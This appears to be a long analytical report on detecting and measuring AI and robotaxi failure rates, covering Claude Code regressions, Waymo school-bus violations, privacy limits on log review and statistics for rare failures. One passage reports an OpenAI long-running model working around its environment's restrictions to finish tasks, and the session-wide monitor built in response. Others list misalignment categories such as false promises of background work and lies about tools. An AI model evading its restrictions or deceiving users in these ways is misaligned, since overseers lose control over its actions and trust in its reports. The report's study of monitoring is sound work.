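OpenAI afterwards committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if it can't measure them well and the A/B results are good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give expert testers more weight, and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers in some cases. A developer could also write testers' impressions into the trigger. For example, if two testers independently raise the same concern, the release could wait until someone finds a way to measure it.

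### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

A year later, Anthropic took much longer to undo some changes to Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints in March and April 2026 to three separate changes.

| Change | Released | Reverted or fixed | Days in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
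| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| An instruction to write shorter answers | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

These times include diagnosis and repair as well as detection. Anthropic made the first change knowing from internal tests that it gave slightly worse results and much shorter delays, and reversed its decision when users said they preferred the better results. A limit on the acceptable loss of quality, set beforehand, might have settled whether to accept this trade-off, which no statistical test could have done.

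The second change contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to discard its earlier reasoning once, but it did so again on every later turn, which made it forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

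The third change had passed several weeks of internal testing. When engineers later removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop in performance.

Because the changes reached different users at different times, their combined effect looked like a vague general decline. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. A fault confined to a few sessions is hard to see in an overall rate. Suppose a bug raises the failure rate from 10% to 20%, but only in the 5% of sessions that users leave idle. The overall rate rises from 10% to 10.5%. The developer would need to grade about 58,000 sessions from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. If it graded only idle sessions, it would need about 200 from each version.

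It would have to choose that group before seeing the results, which is feasible when the change concerns idle sessions. Anthropic has since promised soak periods, gradual rollouts and broader tests for changes that might reduce quality. It also wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version as the public.

### Pausing a long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI paused an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model sometimes worked around the restrictions on its environment when they interfered with its task, whereas earlier models had tended to give up. Existing tests had missed this behaviour, but staff found it during limited, monitored use inside the company.

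OpenAI gives no detection times. Nor does it say how many sessions the model had run, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate.

During the pause, the company turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also built a monitor that tracks the whole session, because a series of individually acceptable steps can add up to something the user would have refused. The monitor can stop the session and prompt the user to review it.

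Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be low in severity. Replaying known failures is a reasonable condition for ending a pause, but it can't measure how often the model still fails, because the next failure may be of another kind. OpenAI therefore restored only limited access and kept monitoring. In July, several weeks after restoring access, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

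### Waymo and Austin's school buses

Outsiders can seldom count failures before and after a fix. A school district in Austin, Texas, could because all 519 of its buses have cameras that film passing cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A contractor filters the footage, and the district's police decide which cars illegally passed a bus that had stopped for children. From August 2025, the cameras repeatedly caught driverless taxis run by Alphabet's Waymo doing this.

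Waymo explained one cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a recall document for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. A software release that reached most cars in mid-September changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on because their software classified them as blocking it. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. The company's Field Safety Committee approved a repair on October 30, and every affected car had it by November 17, eight weeks after the first known case.

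| Date | Event | District's total |
|---|---|---|
| August 19, 2025 | The school year begins | 0 |
| October 29 | The district demands action | 12 |
| November 5 | Waymo assures the district that updates are in place | 14 |
| November 14 | Last violation before the rollout ends | 19 |
| November 17 | All affected cars have the update | 19 |
| December 1 | First violation after the rollout | 20 |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall | 20 |
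| December 11, 12 and 19 | Three more violations | 23 |
| January 12, 2026 | Violation after a remote worker's mistake | 24 |
| January 14 | A further incident, listed by federal investigators | not included in the 24 |
| March 25 | Another incident, added to the federal investigation | not given |

In its letter of November 20, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD complains that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's assurance. But the last of the 19 took place on November 14, three days before the rollout ended, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The five violations therefore show that Waymo gave the assurance too early, but not necessarily that the update failed. The letter also mentions three violations that the district had learned of since November 18, so its count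 was at least four days behind events.

Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* dates one violation to December 1. That violation is better evidence against the update, because every affected car had the update by then. The recall document states that Waymo had already applied the remedy to all the cars, so the recall nine days later was not a second repair.

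FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists the later violations as occurring on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12. December 13 was a Saturday, so the December 12 date in Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* is more likely. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports the March incident.

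### Comparing the counts before and after

The district recorded 19 violations in the 13 weeks up to November 17 and five in the eight weeks from then until January 13. If the rate did not change, then under the Poisson model described earlier, the chance that each of the 24 violations falls in the later period equals that period's share of the exposure. The second row of the table assumes that schools closed for one week at Thanksgiving and two at Christmas.

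| Exposure | Before | After | Change in rate | 95% interval | Chance of five or fewer after, with no real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar weeks | 13.0 | 8.1 | −58% | −88% to +16% | 5% |
| School weeks | 13.0 | 5.2 | −34% | −81% to +82% | 28% |

When we count every calendar week, the update seems to have cut violations by more than half, and the result is close to statistically significant. If we exclude three weeks when there were no children to pick up, the data are consistent with a large improvement, no change or an increase in violations.

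School weeks are still a poor measure of exposure. The right measure is the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus, which Waymo could count from its own recordings. Waymo was expanding in Austin that winter, and if its cars met 50% more stopped buses per school week after the update, violations fell by 56% per encounter, compared with 34% per school week. If the cars drove less at school times, the update may have had no effect.

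Exposure also affects comparisons with human drivers. Koopman, a researcher on the safety of driverless cars, notes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that 24 violations by about 200 cars is 12%, compared with roughly 1% for human drivers. But a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that Waymo's national fleet of about 2,000 cars drives two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles per car. If an ordinary car covers a quarter of that, the gap per mile is threefold rather than twelvefold.

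### Separating the causes

The count also mixes different failures. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the January 12 violation. The Waymo car correctly stopped for the bus. After three other cars had passed the bus, the Waymo car queried a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. A software change that makes cars disregard whether they are blocking a bus could not have prevented this violation.

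Waymo linked only 12 citations, all between September 25 and November 14, to the fault it had repaired. Even if all 12 were in Austin, at least seven of the district's 19 violations had a different cause or no cause that Waymo had identified. Koopman also objects that many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed, which doesn't fit Waymo's explanation.

If all 12 citations belong to the Austin count, the evidence that the update worked depends on how the videos of the four December violations are classified. In a comparison of school days from mid-September, if the old fault caused all four, a fall at least this large would occur by chance 26% of the time. If it caused none of them, the old fault had disappeared, and that result would occur by chance only 0.5% of the time.

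The repair may have worked even though the cars as a whole kept passing buses too often. The total number of violations matters more to parents, and a trigger based on it could have given a clearer answer. Suppose Waymo and the district had agreed on November 17 that the update should cut violations by 90%, from 1.5 to 0.15 per school week. In the sequential test, each violation would multiply the score by 10, and each school week would multiply it by exp(−1.35). The score would have reached 2.6 on December 1, 3.0 on December 11 and 23 on December 12, when the third violation would have raised the alarm. Such a target is easier to choose when the dates are already known, but the example shows that five violations can refute a 90% cut without settling whether violations fell at all.

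### Two views of what was tolerable

In its November letter, the district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. The violation on December 1 was enough to fail this standard, which allowed none. The district's police also pointed out that about 98% of cited drivers had not received a second citation that term.

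Waymo refused to suspend its service. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Waymo also said it had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers, but that figure covers all driving, so it doesn't measure how the cars behave around school buses.

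Under the cost rule above, the district had the better case for a temporary restriction. Hitting a child is an extreme harm, which makes the tolerable failure rate much lower, and the restriction would have kept the cars off the road for only about eight hours a day in one city. Koopman suggests narrower options, such as avoiding known bus stops at the scheduled times. Rolling back to the software from before the August release might have removed the fault Waymo identified, but not the other causes.

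NHTSA reopened the question on November 6, 2026, when it began a recall query (an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate) covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after the update was complete. The rate could still have fallen. If NHTSA counted from the start of the school year until it opened the query, the period after the update was almost four times as long as the one before, so most incidents would fall after the update even if the weekly rate had dropped by 70%. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate how the rate changed.

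Waymo says it has received no citations since March, a period of roughly 20 school weeks excluding the summer holidays. If the claim is accurate and Austin's cameras were still recording, the rate in Austin would be below 0.15 violations per school week by the rule of three, a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025. That would be good evidence that the cars now behave better around buses, but not that the November update caused the improvement, since violations continued for months after it.

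## How privacy limits on logs affect the estimates

Chatbot developers lack the kind of complete record that Austin has from its cameras, which film every car that passes a stopped bus, whether or not its owner agrees. Users' choices, contracts and the developers' own rules keep staff from reviewing many conversations, so developers measure the failure rate only on the rest. If the conversations staff can't review fail more or less often than the ones they can, the estimate will be biased, and reviewing more of the permitted conversations won't correct it.

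### What keeps conversations out of review

OpenAI may train its models on what individuals write in ChatGPT unless they opt out. It does not use temporary chats to improve its models, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. When a user deletes a saved chat, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* lists two exceptions: chats that the company has already separated from the user's account, and chats that it must keep for security or legal reasons.

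Business traffic is even harder to review. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business products or its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. Qualifying organisations can also choose how long OpenAI keeps their data. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, they can choose zero data retention on the API, which leaves no log to sample. For some models, OpenAI may still keep customers' content and have people review it if its classifiers flag a possible policy violation. As explained earlier, these flagged cases can't provide a failure rate by themselves.

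Most of these terms concern training and storage, so they don't rule out every kind of measurement. A developer could probably justify checking temporary chats for cases where the system helped with violence, because that is a safety matter, but it would have a weaker case for searching them for false promises to work in the background.

Besides the exclusions already mentioned, the deployment simulation study by Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement. It also left out OpenAI's own employees and all traffic from Codex, its coding agent, except in a separate study of employees' coding sessions. Attached files were excluded for a technical reason rather than for privacy, but this also limits the estimates. The 1.3 million conversations can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT mishandles an uploaded spreadsheet.

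Companies that build products on someone else's model may see even less. Some of the roughly 200 outside experts at the workshops behind the NIST report by Rao and colleagues complained of "information asymmetry" between those who hold the data and those who need it. The report also cites work on legal obstacles that may prevent a company from sharing logs, such as consent requirements for personal data and promises to business customers. These views come from workshop notes and a review of papers, so they show which problems practitioners recognise, but not how common each one is.

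The workshops left open how often developers should monitor. Anytime-valid tests let a developer check as often as it likes, but deletion rules limit how long it can wait between samples. If logs are deleted after 30 days, a developer that draws one sample at the end of each quarter can't review anything from the first two months.

### Why a larger sample does not help

Let v be the share of conversations open to review, r₁ their failure rate and r₂ the rate among the closed ones. The overall rate is

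r = v × r₁ + (1 − v) × r₂.

A random sample of open conversations estimates r₁, the failure rate among those conversations. If v is the share of conversations that are open and r₂ is the failure rate among the rest, this estimate differs from the overall rate by (1 − v) × (r₂ − r₁) on average, however large the sample is. Losing logs at random would only widen the interval, and the developer could narrow it again by reviewing more of the remaining logs.

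In the first section's example, the open 60% of conversations fail at a rate of 10 per 100,000 and the closed 40% at 20 per 100,000, so the overall rate is 14 per 100,000. The table shows what a developer with a perfect grader would typically report.

| Open conversations reviewed | Failures found | 95% interval per 100,000 | Contains the overall rate of 14? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | Yes |
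| 1,000,000 | 100 | 8.1 to 12.2 | No |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 9.4 to 10.6 | No |

Only the smallest sample gives an interval that contains the true failure rate, because that interval is so wide. Larger samples narrow the interval around an estimate that is too low, so the developer becomes more confident in it.

The developer can instead calculate the range of overall failure rates that the data allow. Without any assumption about the closed conversations, anywhere from none to all of them could be failures. The next table leaves out sampling error and uses a failure rate of exactly 10 per 100,000 for the open conversations.

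| Assumption about the closed conversations | Lowest overall rate per 100,000 | Highest overall rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate as the open ones | 10 | 10 |
| Within a factor of 2 | 8 | 14 |
| Within a factor of 5 | 6.8 | 26 |
| Within a factor of 10 | 6.4 | 46 |
| None | 6 | 40,006 |

The last row is too high to be a useful upper bound. To keep the worst case below 20 per 100,000 without assuming anything about the closed conversations, the developer would need to be able to review all but about 1 in 10,000 conversations. Working backwards from the tolerance is more practical. If the developer can tolerate 20 failures per 100,000, the overall rate is acceptable as long as the closed conversations fail at no more than 35 per 100,000, or 3.5 times the open rate. People who know the product can debate whether the closed rate is likely to stay within that limit.

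Comparing the rate before and after a fix removes some of this uncertainty, but only if the fix works equally well in both groups. Suppose both groups failed at 20 per 100,000 and the fix halves the rate in the open group. If business customers in the closed group supply their own instructions, which override the fix, that group's rate may stay at 20. The overall rate then falls to 14, a drop of 30%, while the developer measures a 50% drop in the open group. The closed group's rate would have to rise by 15 per 100,000 to cancel the improvement. So the developer can often be fairly confident that a fix helped overall without knowing by how much.

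Some of the difference between the groups may come from what people use the system for, and the reweighting described earlier for test prompts can correct for that. Suppose false promises occur only in long tasks, in 100 of every 100,000, and long tasks make up 10% of open conversations but 40% of closed ones. The closed rate is then 40 per 100,000 and the overall rate 22. A developer can calculate this from the open conversations if it knows how many long tasks its business customers run, even if it can't read them. The result is right only if long tasks fail equally often in both groups, which the developer can't check from the open logs.

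If a user who has opted out of training gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still use the whole conversation for training. But rated conversations are a very selective sample. Suppose opted-out users have a million conversations, 100 of which contain failures, and they rate a fifth of the failures but only 1% of the other conversations. The rated conversations then have a failure rate of about 200 per 100,000, 20 times the true rate. Adding them to a random sample as ordinary conversations would distort the estimate more than leaving them out.

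### Diagnosing faults without reading the conversations

Access controls can also delay a repair after users have reported a problem. In August and early September 2025, three bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), one sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on August 31. Another corrupted the output of several models from August 25, and a third, in a compiler, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The bugs had different symptoms and rates on different hardware, so the reports didn't point to a single cause.

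Anthropic's tests had not shown the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's postmortem, which explains that internal controls also limit how and when engineers can see users' conversations, especially those that nobody has reported as feedback. These controls protected users but kept engineers from the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs. According to Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), the company had identified the causes and deployed mitigations by September 12, 18 days after the output corruption began.

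Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of those days were due to the privacy controls. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, thought the most interesting omission was the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of software. Better tests might have caught the compiler bug without anyone reading a conversation.

In this case, counting failures required less access to conversations than explaining them. An automated grader could have scored a random sample of conversations without showing any to an engineer. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were affected, a random sample of 20 would have had a 97% chance of including at least one affected request, though many affected answers may have looked normal. To find the cause, engineers needed the details of particular failures. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and tools for investigating feedback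 without sacrificing privacy. Seven months later, in the Claude Code case, it still depended on users, and it credits those who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with enabling it to find the faults.

### Summaries in place of conversations

Anthropic had already built a system for studying conversations that its staff don't read. It published the system as Clio in 2024 and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026, as a note on Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) records. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

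1. Claude answers a question about each conversation in a sample, such as what task the user wants done, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm groups similar answers into clusters.
3. The system drops clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. Claude writes a title and a short description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
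5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals private information. The system then arranges the rest into a hierarchy for staff to browse.

Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations with this method at $48.81. On 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, it identified the topics with 94% accuracy. The method can also reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. When Tamkin and colleagues compared its clusters with the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers, they found that the classifiers often missed sexually explicit content when a user had asked for a translation.

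In 2026, Anthropic let outsiders use the system for the first time. The partners were a Stanford laboratory that studies how people work with AI, an Oxford laboratory that studies how they feel while using it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), each partner wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations per partner from April and May. The partners received only cluster descriptions and counts. The samples excluded data from Team, Enterprise and API customers, and METR's sample of coding sessions came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

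This design suits common patterns better than rare failures. According to Anthropic, for example, the Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations. But if a failure occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 250,000 contains 2.5 failures on average, and 8% of such samples contain none. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. To reach 50 in this sample, a failure would have to occur in 20 per 100,000 conversations, and the algorithm would have to put every case in the same cluster.

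Failures are unlikely to end up in one cluster if conversations are grouped by the user's task. A false promise about a spreadsheet would be grouped with other conversations about spreadsheets, and one about a novel with other conversations about fiction. Even if a sample of 5 million conversations contained 50 failures, they would probably be spread over many clusters. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to release, so a few failures could end up in a mixed group whose description doesn't mention them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the system isn't useful for rare behaviours and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

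METR chose a period that included the release of a new Claude model so that it could compare use before and after. A developer who judged a fix this way could mistake an ineffective fix for a working one if the failure is rare. If the failure occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 125,000 from before the fix would contain 1.25 failures on average. If the fix did nothing, an equal sample from after it would still have a 29% chance of containing none.

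Before giving the partners their results, Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster and redacted or removed some, mostly to avoid publicising ways around Claude's safeguards. The redacted or removed clusters covered between 3% and 4.3% of each partner's conversations. This share is too small to distort a study of common habits, but it includes far more conversations than the 2.5 in which a rare failure might occur. The redactions would remove exactly the cases needed to measure how often users defeat the safeguards.

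Tamkin and colleagues report that for its own safety work, Anthropic drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic can therefore see some of what outsiders can't. This gives users less privacy, which Anthropic accepts for safety investigations but not for research.

### Counting a preset failure

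A developer that already knows which failure it is looking for can ask a fixed question about every conversation, such as "Does the assistant promise to keep working after the conversation ends?", and count the answers without clustering the conversations. Anthropic recommends this kind of classification for estimating how common something is. It warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and that descriptions tend to exaggerate problems. If the question requires naming a flaw in every conversation, every answer will name one, so the answers need a "nothing notable" option.

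If three of 250,000 conversations contain the failure, the 95% interval runs from 0.25 to 3.5 per 100,000. If none do, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.2 per 100,000. Anthropic would suppress a category this small in released data, but readers can sometimes recover the count by subtracting the "no" answers from the total. Anthropic doesn't treat recovering a count this way as a privacy violation in itself.

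Grading errors are a bigger problem. A grader with 99.99% specificity would wrongly flag about 25 of the 250,000 conversations, ten times the expected number of real failures. People would normally read the flagged conversations to remove the false flags, but the pilot's partners couldn't do that. The 94% accuracy figure doesn't help, because it concerns topics, and Anthropic advises against citing it for questions about how the model behaved.

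The partners first tested their questions on the public WildChat conversations, which they could read. Anthropic reported that some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld the results of one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

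### Adding noise to the count

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee in place of suppressed categories and model-written checks. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use it in a system for summarising chatbot conversations. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one conversation and any set of results E,

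P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ E) + δ.

With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result by at most about 10%. Someone who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether a particular conversation was in the data.

Liu and colleagues group conversations with a differentially private algorithm, add random noise to each group's size, and skip groups whose noisy size is too small. A language model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and uses only the most frequent keywords in the final summary. This protects privacy without relying on a model to recognise private details, but it hides rare failures at least as thoroughly as Clio does, partly because a summary can't include a failure that the list has no word for.

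For a single count, however, the loss of accuracy can be tiny. The method that Liu and colleagues use for counts adds a random whole number to the count, choosing j with probability proportional to e^(−ε|j|). The size of this noise depends on ε, not on the number of conversations. The table shows the typical error in a count of failures that occur at a rate of 1 in 100,000, assuming a perfect grader.

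| Conversations graded | Expected failures | Error from chance alone | Error with noise, ε = 1 | Error with noise, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 14 |
| 25,000,000 | 250 | 15.8 | 15.9 | 21 |

In a sample the size of the pilot's, strong privacy protection makes the count useless. With 25 million conversations, the developer could publish a count at ε = 1 with almost no loss of accuracy. Tamkin and colleagues rejected differential privacy for Clio because it is hard to use with rich written descriptions, but that objection doesn't apply to a failure count.

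In this form, differential privacy protects each conversation separately rather than all of a user's conversations together. Giving the same protection to a user with ten conversations in the sample takes about ten times as much noise. Differential privacy also limits only what the published number reveals. A grader must still process the logs, so the method can't make up for conversations that the developer never stored or may not analyse.

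### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders could use conversations that people have agreed to publish instead of private logs. WildChat contains a million such conversations, collected between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for consent. OpenAI tested whether these could substitute for its own logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, had each of five OpenAI models write a new final reply, and compared the failure rates with those in live traffic.

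The predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11, for failures whose rates span four orders of magnitude. In the narrower comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. The error with public conversations is smaller than one might expect, given that they were two to three years old. Predictions this accurate can distinguish a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000.

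A threefold error is too large to judge most fixes, since a fix that halves the failure rate changes it by only a factor of two. Testing both versions on the same conversations should cancel part of the error, but Williams and colleagues found that WildChat conversations correctly predicted which of two models would do better only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors, of about 37-fold, in the six of eight misalignment categories that involve agents (systems that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks). These six include false promises of background work, lies about tools and calculator hacking. A few very large errors probably account for much of that figure, because the average across all eight categories was only 3.6-fold. The weakness in agent categories still makes sense, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations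 had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

Outsiders also can't see the models' private reasoning. When the researchers hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. For concealed uncertainty, where a model hides its doubts from the user, the error roughly tripled.

Newer collections may do better. Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, a public platform that pools real conversations for outside researchers. Anka Reuel of Stanford, one of its leaders, objects that there is no independent source to corroborate what companies publish about the use of their products. But a collection of volunteers' conversations leaves out everyone who didn't volunteer, and making the collection larger doesn't correct for that.

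### Why the limits are worth having

People tell chatbots things that could seriously harm them if others found out. The threat model for Anthropic's pilot lists examples such as showing that a named person discussed a bankruptcy, inferring that someone has a serious illness, or exposing members of a small religious congregation. Logs are harder to keep both useful and private when failures are rare. If a failure occurred in only three conversations, a description detailed enough to help an engineer might also let a friend recognise the user.

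Anthropic had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results. They identified none, but they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which will hide even more rare failures. Annamalai and colleagues found that a local copy of Clio could leak private details, and they dispute that the audit settles the question.

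Weaker privacy could also make the estimates less accurate. Tamkin and colleagues recognise that some users may find a system like theirs invasive and lose trust in the company. If those users opt out, switch to temporary chats or stop discussing sensitive subjects, the developer has fewer conversations to analyse, and those conversations are less typical of overall use.

### Measuring the closed conversations

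One remedy is to run the grader where the data already are and send back only counts. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing. Willing (2026), in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*, reports that this service is meant to let the company monitor for risky activity while supporting zero data retention, under which a provider discards a customer's data right after processing them. A similar service, or a grader on the customer's own computers, could count failures in business traffic.

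The main problem is that the developer can't check the grader's results afterwards. The grader in the earlier example flagged 18 conversations per 100,000 when the true failure rate was 10. If business conversations triggered twice as many false flags, it would flag 28 at the same true rate, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the AI failed more often for business customers. The customer's staff would have to label a random sample of conversations so that the developer could correct the estimate. The developer also can't regrade old conversations when it improves the grader, so it has to run the old and new graders side by side for a while.

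A consented panel avoids that difficulty. The developer asks a random sample of business customers and opted-out users to let people review some of their conversations, perhaps for payment. Even a small panel can narrow the bounds considerably. If reviewers find no failures in 10,000 panel conversations, the rule of three puts the failure rate in closed traffic below 30 per 100,000. In the earlier example, where 60% of traffic is open and fails at a rate of 10 per 100,000, the upper bound on the overall rate falls from 40,006 to 18 per 100,000.

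That ceiling holds only if the panel resembles the rest of the closed group. People with the most sensitive conversations are the least likely to join, and those who join may be more careful about what they write. If a third of those invited accept, we know no more about the other two-thirds than before. Asking for permission or feedback after each conversation has a similar weakness. A participant in the NIST workshops warned that automated requests for feedback tend to get answers only from unhappy users.

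Audited aggregates would help outsiders who doubt a developer's figures. The Imperial College audit tested whether the pilot's results protected users, not whether the counts were accurate. To check a failure rate, an auditor would need the sampling rule, the grader's instructions and a random set of conversations to label in confidence. This would give another party access to private data, and it would take time. Anthropic began working with its three partners in February 2026 and published the first results in August. It describes the pilot as resource-intensive and slow by its own standards. An audit of the open conversations also wouldn't measure failures in the closed ones.

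Developers could publish the share of traffic that each exclusion removes, with almost no loss of privacy. Readers could then calculate how much higher the failure rate in the excluded conversations would have to be for the overall rate to become intolerable.

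## Severe failures too rare to count

Developers lack data on severe failures partly because of privacy limits and partly because such failures are rare. An AI agent might wipe a company's database once in 10 million uses. Even a developer that could read every log would find few such cases, and even fewer after a successful fix.

### How much use a rare failure requires

By the rule of three, a developer needs about 30 million cases without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10 million. That figure assumes the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only a fraction c of failures (its recall), the developer needs 3/(c × r) cases with no failure detected to rule out a rate of r. At 80% recall, ruling out 1 in 10 million takes 37.5 million cases. The times in the table assume perfect recall.

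| Rate to rule out | Clean cases, perfect recall | Clean cases, 50% recall | Time at 10,000 human reviews a day | Time at 10 million model-graded cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 3 days | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 6 million | 300 days | 7 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 60 million | 8 years | 3 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 6 billion | 820 years | 300 days |

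Only a model grader can review as many cases as the lower rows require. With a specificity of 99.99%, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 of 30 million cases, few enough for people to read. Missed failures are a harder problem, because measuring recall requires known failures and the developer has almost none. The developer can plant some in the logs. If the grader catches all of 300 planted failures, its recall is probably at least 99%, but only for the kinds of failure the developer thought to plant.

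Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10 million requires 30 million cases with no real failures, 47 million with one, or 78 million with three.

Comparing failure rates before and after a fix is just as demanding. Suppose a developer finds 10 severe failures before a fix and 3 in the same amount of use afterwards. If the fix did nothing, each of the 13 was equally likely to fall in either period, and the chance of 3 or fewer in the later one is 378/8,192, or 4.6%. That narrowly passes a one-sided test at the 5% level but fails a two-sided one. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the failure rate runs from a 95% fall to a 16% rise. For an 80% chance of detecting a fix that halves the rate, the developer would need roughly 40 failures before the fix and 20 after it. Developers should not delay a fix to collect that many failures when each is as severe as a wiped database.

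### The argument from safety-critical software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. The most often quoted target for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend this target as reasonable because 1,000 aircraft that met it would have about a one-in-ten chance of even one such failure over 30 years. But they argue that nobody can show that complex software meets it.

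Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the assessor starts with no opinion about its failure rate. The probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is then

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of 1,000 more, but only a 0.1% chance of reaching a million. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the assessor must first observe a billion, which would take one computer 114,000 years. A strong prior belief can replace some of that testing, but then the conclusion rests almost entirely on that belief. In one example, an assessor who wants a median of a million hours to the next failure, but can test for only 1,000, must essentially believe in the million hours before the test begins.

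Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing each one improves reliability less.

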